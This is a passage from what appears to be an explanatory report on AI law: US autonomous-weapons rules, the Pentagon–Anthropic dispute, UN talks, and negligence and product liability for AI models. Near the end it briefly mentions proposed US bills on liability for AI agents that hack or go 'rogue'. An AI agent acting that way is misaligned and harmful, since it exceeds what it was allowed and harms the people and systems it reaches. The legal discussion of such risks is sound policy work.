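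According to Just Security, dereliction of duty is the most realistic charge for Minab. Under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, a court-martial can convict someone who negligently failed to perform a duty they knew or should have known about. The prosecutor would not have to prove intent to hit a school, but would have to identify whose job it was to update or check the record. The charge applies only to uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst or an engineer at Palantir could not face it.

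## Military directives and the UN talks on autonomous weapons

A court-martial can act only after an attack has gone wrong. Governments also make rules that apply earlier, when an army designs, buys or switches on a weapon. The American military's Directive 3000.09 is among the most detailed public examples. In Geneva, states have spent more than a decade discussing whether to have international rules as well.

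### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then US deputy defence secretary, issued the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Under both versions, an autonomous weapon selects its own targets but may still have an operator who can override it.

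A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that homes in on a formation an operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a valley for anything resembling a tank is autonomous. The distinction can be unclear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether a swarm that finds and attacks them one by one is still attacking a group that a person selected.

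The directive requires developers to design both kinds of weapon so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Just Security notes that in 2016 the American mission to the UN called this vagueness deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances.

Under the directive, developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The tests should give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. Operators need understandable controls and clear procedures for switching functions off. Unlike the aviation standards, the directive sets no maximum failure rate. Developers must reduce the risk of hitting unintended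 targets to "acceptable levels", which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is acceptable.

Most new autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before anyone puts them into service. The officials check the design, the plans for testing or its results, and the legal review. They do not have to review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
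- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on deployment, again only against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by disabling electronics.

The system that shoots down drones over a closed area near a port would probably be exempt if an operator could watch it and stop it. If the planner left nobody able to intervene, it would need the three officials' approval. It would also need approval if the military wanted it to fire at swimmers, because none of the exemptions for autonomous weapons covers attacks on people. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

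A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Smaller changes still require further testing. These requirements partly address the problem of the retrained model that began to mistake water tankers for military vehicles, although someone would have to notice that the change was substantial. If that model only recommended targets to an officer, the directive might not apply, because it covers only weapon systems.

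### Why it does not require a human in the loop

Pentagon officials often describe the rules as stricter than they are. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require a human in the loop. It defines weapons that attack without further human input and sets out a procedure for approving them, from which some defensive weapons are exempt.

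The required judgement can come earlier, when a commander chooses where and for how long to use the weapon. As the example of the port showed, a well-informed planner may have more control this way than an operator who approves shots he cannot assess. But under the directive, the senior officials decide whether a particular planner's control is enough.

Just Security says the directive does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and that it knows of no reports that the United States has deployed any. That may be accurate about current practice, but it overstates the text's restrictions, because the three officials could approve such a weapon at any time.

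The Pentagon's plans are also moving away from keeping a human in the loop. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The Pentagon expects "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

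### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive and requires him to review it every year after that. Its purpose is to speed up the military's adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It does not require Hegseth to keep or drop the phrase about appropriate human judgement. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action, so a human on the loop would be enough.

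A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, warning that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also worried that an enemy might cause such an accident on purpose. If a foreign military manipulated an American drone so that it killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases and airspace to American forces, which could hurt the United States more than losing the drone. Gallego asked how the new directive would guard against such manipulation, and whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

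The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive. It may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some rules may stay secret even if the directive is published. The 2023 text remains the best public guide, but outsiders cannot be certain that it still governs every weapon.

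The military is meanwhile building an organisation to use these weapons. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported on a 30 November memo about a new command that is to combine the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. The command should begin operating by October 2027.

### Congress and its auditors

Congress could put the rules in a statute, which a defence secretary could not rewrite alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would do so (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. People must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The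 Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses.

These requirements still allow a human on the loop. Their main benefit would be a record of how a weapon chose its target, which would help investigators work out who knew what. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

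The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It requires the department to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. In the summer, Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law, because both chambers have to agree on one text. The November memo on the new command still allowed for the possibility that Congress would not pass the necessary legislation. This suggests that Congress had not yet settled at least some of these questions, but it does not show what had happened to the rules on human judgement.

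The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on 14 October about ten of the more than 300 AI projects the Pentagon is building. Some identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. The office compared them with existing guidance, a 2021 memo on responsible AI that calls for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once in use.

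Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 12% to 74%. Some projects were also at an early stage, and the memo is non-binding guidance. The staffing figures are stronger evidence of a problem. The division that teaches the rest of the Pentagon about responsible AI had permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled three of the posts by February 2026. The auditors recommended fixing the shortage and clarifying who oversees this work. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

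In a speech in January, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A supplier can also limit how the military uses its product. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions. Liang calls the Pentagon's response in February and March unprecedented coercion of a leading American technology firm.

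The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In late March, a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case continued. But in April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Both rulings were preliminary, so neither settled whether the government may designate a supplier a risk for insisting on such limits.

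The government mainly argues that a software company should not decide how the country fights, because commanders answer to elected leaders and the company does not. Trump's memorandum turned this into policy. It requires the government to ensure that no company can disable, secretly change or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

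This argument is convincing against a supplier that could switch off a system during a battle. It is weaker against a restriction in a contract, because a commander knows about the restriction beforehand and can plan around it by buying a different model. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a developer may know more about its model's failures than the customer. The restriction would also have made a practical difference, because Directive 3000.09 permits such weapons after review.

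But a company's terms of use are a fragile safeguard, because its managers can change them and a competitor can offer the same service without them. The definition of "fully autonomous" also matters. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, but someone who reads the contract more narrowly might think a weapon is acceptable as long as a person is watching the screen. Neither restriction would have stopped the military from using Claude to rank targets for human approval, as it reportedly did in the war with Iran.

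### What the UN group drafted

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts spent 30 days in formal meetings discussing what it called elements of an instrument, but did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

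The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person has set the target's parameters. It also counts if it can be used only to destroy objects, so the word "lethal" does not limit the definition much.

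The draft would prohibit three uses of autonomous weapons. The first is using a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, for example because it is inherently indiscriminate. The second is using one whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. The third is directing one at civilians or civilian objects. The first and third restate existing law for a new kind of weapon. The second could matter more for learned systems, because it would require a commander to know what the weapon is likely to do where she sends it.

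For all other autonomous weapons, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself;
- restrict it to military objects within a defined perimeter;
- prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning while in use;
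- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself.

The planner's hour-long defence of a closed patch of sea fits these limits well. A drone that patrols a city for weeks and attacks whatever resembles a fighter would violate the restriction to military objects, if that phrase excludes people. But the draft gives no numbers, and most of its limits are worded as things states "should" do.

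The phrase "context-appropriate" left room for disagreement about when a person must be involved. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked delegates whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether earlier, indirect control can be enough. Allowing indirect control would bring the UN text close to the American directive.

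The draft states that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. Under it, states must keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and have ways to investigate possible violations. The draft also recommends, but does not require, training and understandable controls. These measures would help an investigator find out what happened, but they would not change the mental element of war crimes, so the officer who approved the strike on the farm workers' van would be no easier to convict.

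### What changed in September

The group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026, after the text had changed considerably. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from 3 September. The comparison below relies on what the chair and delegates said about the final text.

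| Matter | December 2025 draft | September 2026 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system that "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | A system that "is capable of" doing so, whatever its designers' purpose |
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly |
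| Modified weapons | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting | No consensus on when and how to review changes |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | States should prevent significant changes without human intervention | France listed limits on such changes as missing |
| Testing | Realistic simulations of operational use | France listed technical details of testing as missing |
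| Accountability | States must be able to investigate possible violations, and should provide training and understandable controls | General measures remain, but France listed practical implementation as missing |

The gap on modified weapons is serious for learned systems, such as the retrained model that mistook water tankers for military vehicles. The December draft would have called for a new review if a modification significantly affected how the weapon chose targets. The American delegate said the group needed more time on this point.

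The new definition is broader in one respect. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly complete a whole mission by itself, although in practice an operator decides whether it attacks. Under the chair's interpretation, its capability would bring it within the definition. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends instead on how the military intends the weapon to engage targets, so a promise about how troops will use it could more easily affect its classification.

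The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that staff have picked out and a class of targets from which the weapon selects. A weapon that selects within a class remains covered. Directive 3000.09 draws almost the same line, and both have the same difficulty when the tanks scatter.

Supporters of a treaty were disappointed with the text but unwilling to reject it. Panama's delegate regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control and of ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

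### A mandate until 2028

The treaty's review conference, which meets every five years, then considered the elements and ended on 21 November with an agreement to develop an instrument over the next two years. The expert group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted states to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

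The states settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Agreeing to negotiate would have made a treaty the expected result. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

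In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Under the consensus rule, a single objection can block agreement despite these majorities.

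### What the states disagree about

Russia's delegate said in September that international humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions. He added that the weapons could reduce harm in war, an argument Arkin also makes. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its own methods.

The United States praised the new definition and the passages on human control. It wanted the group to keep working on how existing law applies, through more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This would give states useful detail, but it would also let every government continue its programmes in the meantime, which the treaty's supporters regard as the main problem.

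Turkey joined the September consensus with many reservations. It said that the text creates no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it does not want a UN document to make that treaty's rules binding on all states. It also rejected any reading that would require constant, direct human control, and any duty to share source code or training data. The consensus is weaker than it appears, because states can still deny that even the agreed text binds them.

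Austria argued that another round of discussion would solve nothing. It said that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way and weaken it. This is a good answer to Russia, because states can all accept that an attacker must take precautions and still disagree about whether a weapon may search for targets for a week without supervision. Campaigners add that time is short. In their joint statement *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots pointed to growing reports that armies are already deploying the weapons, and feared that military practice would soon be hard to reverse.

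The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty with clearer limits than the expert group's elements. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects are unpredictable, and would restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would apply however well a weapon distinguishes fighters from civilians, so it would avoid much of the argument about error rates. It would also rule out weapons that several armies may want. In August the ICRC (2026) urged states to keep the draft's definition intact, because every other rule depends on it.

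Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. That would remove the veto, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. The mine treaty reduced the use of mines even without the United States, Russia and China, but several European members decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack. South Africa favours negotiations but warned that moving the talks could split states into rival groups.

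### Nuclear weapons

Rival powers have found it easier to agree on human control of nuclear weapons than of autonomous weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is a political commitment that does not define control or provide for inspections. Neither government gave up much, since leaders have strong reasons of their own not to leave this decision to a machine.

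The Senate committee's draft bill would turn a similar commitment into American law. It would prohibit using AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

A person can make the final decision and still depend on software for the facts. Suppose that a warning system detects 99% of real nuclear attacks and raises one false alarm every ten years, and that a real attack comes once in a thousand years. The chance that any given alarm is real is then only about 1% (0.00099 ÷ 0.10099). A president who has a few minutes to respond and does not know this figure might order a retaliatory launch against a country that had not attacked, even though the launch decision remained under human control throughout.

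In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report to be a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He made that judgement before any leader had to decide anything. In a 2022 statement, the United States, Britain and France promised human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. That includes assessing warnings, as Petrov did, whereas the Lima statement covers only the decision itself.

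## How a claim for compensation works

The families of the farm workers in the white van may never find a court that will hear their case. People injured by software in a hospital or on a road can usually sue, but they have to prove every element of their claim. For negligence, they must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty and harm resulting from the breach. For product liability, they must prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The family of the man with the torn aorta might try both.

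### Whom to sue

The hospital is the easiest defendant to sue because it plainly owed the man a duty of care and must pay for its doctor's carelessness. A court would judge her conduct by the standards of her profession. The family could also sue the supplier of the triage model, or the company whose general-purpose model the supplier built on. They have good reason to sue all three, because each defendant will probably blame the others and one may be unable to pay.

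A duty of care is harder to establish for companies further from the patient. Mondaq's *AI Liability*, a summary of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, reports that whether a company in the supply chain owes a duty will depend heavily on the facts. A developer that provides updates may have assumed a duty, and one that created a "source of danger" could also be liable. A supplier that retrains its model every quarter could therefore face a greater risk of liability than one that never updates its model after selling it, even though the model without updates may be more dangerous.

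The success of a negligence claim also depends on the type of loss. Courts readily compensate death and injury but are much less willing to compensate purely financial losses. Someone who is refused a loan because of a faulty credit score may have no negligence claim.

### How much care is enough

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. He proposed that a defendant owes a precaution when

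B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm.

Suppose a triage model can lose accuracy as a hospital's patients change, and continuous monitoring, which costs $200,000 a year, would catch this in time. Without monitoring, each hospital has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a $10 million harm. The expected harm (P × L) for one hospital is $10,000 a year, so the hospital need not buy the monitoring. For a developer serving 100 hospitals, the expected harm is $1 million a year. If one system can monitor them all for $200,000 a year, the developer should buy it, as should any developer serving more than 20 hospitals.

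The developer is also better placed to discover the danger. At these rates, a single hospital would see such a harm once in 1,000 years, but the developer would see one about every ten years, and probably many near misses in between.

The result depends on how much harm monitoring prevents. If it prevented only 15%, or $150,000 a year, the developer could reasonably do without it. If each hospital needed its own $200,000 system, nobody would have to buy one. But a hospital would still have to take cheaper precautions. If a $3,000 yearly check would halve its risk and so prevent $5,000 in expected harm, a hospital that skips it is careless.

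Judges rarely have such precise numbers, and English courts weigh the same factors without the formula. P is especially uncertain for a learned system, because the developer may not know how often the model fails until it has paid for monitoring. A judge must also estimate the risk after somebody has died, when the risk looks more obvious than it did beforehand. Under this test, a victim also gets no compensation if the risk was too expensive to remove.

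### Proving that the carelessness caused the harm

The family must show that the man would probably have survived if the defendant had taken proper care. If they sue the supplier, they must show that its carelessness produced the low score and that the score led to his discharge. Evidence that the doctor barely looked at the score and would have sent him home anyway would help the supplier's defence.

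Deciding claims on statistics alone can give strange results. Suppose that the model misses ten patients in a year, all of whom die, and that a properly tested version would have missed only six of them. The supplier's carelessness caused four deaths, but nobody knows which four. Each family can show only a 40% chance that the carelessness caused their relative's death, so under the usual "more likely than not" standard all ten could lose. If the better version would have missed only four, the chance is 60% and all ten could win, including the four families whose relatives would have died anyway.

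Engineers can run the better version of the software on the man's record and see what score it gives him, a kind of test that is rarely possible with, say, a toxic chemical. If no better version exists, an expert could train one with the missing safeguards. Because training involves chance, the expert might repeat it 20 times and count how often the resulting model detects the man's condition. These tests are possible only if someone has kept his record, the training data and the version that was running that night, so a claim can depend on whether the court makes the supplier hand them over.

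### When an error is a defect

American law distinguishes three kinds of product defect. If a copy of the triage model is corrupted and behaves differently from the version its developer approved, it has a manufacturing defect. The maker must pay for the harm this defect causes, even if the maker was careful. If every copy makes the same mistake, the claimant must usually allege a design defect. A missing warning can also be a defect, for instance if the supplier never told hospitals that the model's training data contained only a few cases of torn aorta.

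A wrong output does not by itself prove a design defect. Every diagnostic test misses some patients, and buyers may know the error rate. Many American courts therefore ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer at an acceptable cost. Suppose that a group of hospitals sees ten patients with torn aortas a year, and the model misses three, who are sent home and die. A more sensitive version would miss only one, but the hospitals would keep 2,000 more healthy people overnight each year, at $1,500 each. That would cost $3 million and save two lives. If a court values each life at $10 million, the benefit is $20 million and the original design is defective. If the more sensitive version led the hospitals to keep 20,000 more healthy people overnight, it would cost $30 million and the original design would not be defective.

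This calculation closely resembles Hand's test, so liability for a defective design is less strict than its name suggests.

A fair comparison has to include patients other than the claimant. Two equally accurate models often make mistakes on different people, so almost every victim can find some model that would have got her own case right. The retrained model that mistook water tankers for military vehicles shows that an overall average is not enough either, so a court should also compare how the models perform on groups the developer could have identified in advance, such as patients with back pain. Even if a model makes fewer mistakes than doctors, its design could still be defective if a much safer version would have cost little more.

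Under European law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, that every device in a group with a potential defect may count as defective, even without proof that the particular device has the fault. This reasoning suits copies of a learned model well, because they share the same flaws.

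### Whether software is a product

American product liability law developed around physical objects. *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* (McCarty, 2026) notes that software supplied as a service has typically been less exposed to it. Courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, but not a book on mushrooms whose errors led to readers being poisoned. A triage score seems closer to the chart, because people use it as a technical tool. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the maker of the chatbot Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no appellate precedent.

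The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lists software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services, and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information such as an e-book is not a product, and neither is free software developed outside any business. A court may have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is a fault in the software or just bad information.

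### The EU's new directive

The new directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products first supplied or used commercially in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. (A correction published in May 2026 includes that day, though many summaries say "after 9 December".) If the hospital bought its triage model before then, the family would generally have to rely on the old rules. A later substantial modification could bring the model under the new rules.

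Modifying an AI system can also change who is liable. According to Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, a company that trains an AI system on its own data could become liable as its manufacturer under the new German law. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on local patients' data should check whether this makes it responsible for the changes.

The family may sue the manufacturer of the model or of a defective component, such as a general-purpose model inside it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used for work, but not for discrimination or purely financial losses. They have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, normally with an overall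 limit of ten years.

To get evidence, the claimants first have to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. The most useful documents would be the supplier's test results for torn aortas and a record of which version was in use.

The family must still prove defect, damage and causation, but the court will presume a defect if:

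- the supplier fails to disclose the evidence it was supposed to;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

A wrong triage score is rarely an obvious malfunction. The family also can't rely on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which don't apply yet, though medical device rules already do. Once the family has shown a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

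A further presumption may suit learned systems better. The court must presume a defect or the causal link if the family shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. This may add little where claimants need only show that something is more likely than not, but it could matter a great deal in Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

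| The supplier's argument | What happens under the directive |
|---|---|
| The model was sound when we sold it, and an update made it worse | No defence if the update was within the supplier's control |
| It became unsafe only because we issued no update | No defence if the update was necessary for safety and within its control |
| The doctor should have noticed the mistake | The supplier still owes the family the full amount |
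| Our contract with the hospital limits our liability | No effect on the family's claim |
| A better model came out afterwards, but that does not make ours defective | Correct, if this is the family's only evidence |
| Scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect | A defence, unless national law excludes it |

The rules on updates matter most for systems that learn after sale. Courts must consider the effect of that learning when deciding whether a product is defective. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The maker of Matthias's robot pet could no longer avoid paying for an injured child simply because the pet had learned to gallop after leaving the factory.

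The last argument in the table, often called the development-risk defence, is narrow because it depends on the state of scientific knowledge, not on what the supplier knew. A supplier that never tested its model on torn aortas could have discovered the problem with such a test. The defence would be more plausible for a type of failure that no known test could reveal.

### Which countries have adopted it

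Each member state must turn the directive into national law. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished in early November, with 12 states partway through and 13, including France and Spain, reporting no significant progress. It did not list Germany as finished, although Germany had published its new act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft, although its government had said it would meet the deadline of 9 December.

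If a country is late in writing a directive into national law, a claimant there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to seek damages from the state for the delay.

The national laws may also differ, even though the directive is meant to prevent this. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for technical difficulty, which makes the presumption easier to obtain. Germany has extended disclosure to third parties, so a court could order a data supplier to produce records even if the family had not sued the supplier. A&O Shearman adds that an independent expert can examine source code or training data while only the other side's lawyers have access.

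In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's carelessness caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. A family suing a hospital that used a model but did not make or modify it must therefore rely on national negligence law, without those presumptions.

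### Reforms in Britain and the United States

Great Britain still uses a 1987 product liability act that covers "goods or electricity". On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission proposed extending it to software and AI systems. Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* describes an unusual proposal for cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. The defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to disprove it. Legal costs aside, a supplier would contest the defect only if it thought it had a better than even chance of success. This would encourage suppliers with good evidence to produce it. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the law won't change unless the government legislates.

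California's much narrower rule, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others were at fault.

A supplier in California can no longer defend itself by saying that the model learned on its own to miss torn aortas, but it can still say that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. That defense is close to Matthias's argument and may work almost as well in a negligence case. California's rule may be most useful in practice when a jury divides fault between several parties, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when it assigned Tesla a third of the blame for a fatal crash. The rule should stop a defendant from assigning part of the blame to the software, which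 cannot pay damages.

Congress has several competing proposals, but none appears to have become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI. A more detailed discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would allow negligence and strict liability claims against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Claimants would not have to identify a safer alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

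In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. Whether that would displace AB 316 would depend on the bill's wording. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

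### The case for strict liability

Under Hand's test, a single hospital that reasonably goes without monitoring owes nothing to the victim of the resulting $10 million harm. Strict liability would make it pay. Supporters think this is fairer because the hospital benefits from the model and can spread the cost across many patients, while the victim would otherwise bear all of it at once. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) quotes the Law Commission's similar point that manufacturers can insure themselves or raise prices. The Commission also thinks strict liability helps injured people who would struggle to prove fault.

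Strict liability can also improve safety where courts lack information. In a negligence case, a judge might notice that the developer did not monitor the model but miss an engineer's decision two years earlier to leave a thousand incomplete records out of the data. If the developer must pay for every harm the model causes, it has a reason to get that decision right even if nobody finds out about it. It also has a reason to withdraw even a carefully built model from settings where the remaining harm exceeds the benefit.

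### The case against

The strongest argument against strict liability is that it can discourage the use of machines that are safer than people. The careful hospital's doctors missed nine fatal conditions a year when they worked alone, and three with the triage model. The hospital owed nothing for the nine deaths if its doctors took reasonable care, but if strict liability applied to every mistake involving the model, it would owe $10 million for each of the three, or $30 million. A hospital worried about its budget might keep the model switched off, and six more patients a year would die.

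The EU directive largely avoids this problem because it requires a defect as well as a mistake. A court might find that a model that misses only three such patients is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and therefore not defective. The objection is much stronger against a law that makes companies pay for every error. A legislature could also treat human and machine errors alike by compensating both from a common fund, but this would weaken the incentive to avoid errors unless hospitals that made more of them paid more into the fund.

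Industry objects that liability raises prices and discourages innovation. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) records that Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce warned at a parliamentary hearing that the draft act could make products more expensive and damage Germany as a place to do business. He was particularly concerned about the protection of trade secrets, and parliament later strengthened that protection.

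Developers who must pay for all the harm their products cause may abandon some products that would have done more good than harm, because they can seldom charge for the full value of the lives their products save. This is a reason to subsidise unusually valuable products, or to keep liability limited to defects. Higher prices alone are a weak objection to making developers pay, because someone has to bear the cost of an injury whether or not the developer does.

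### Firms too poor to pay and insurers that will not

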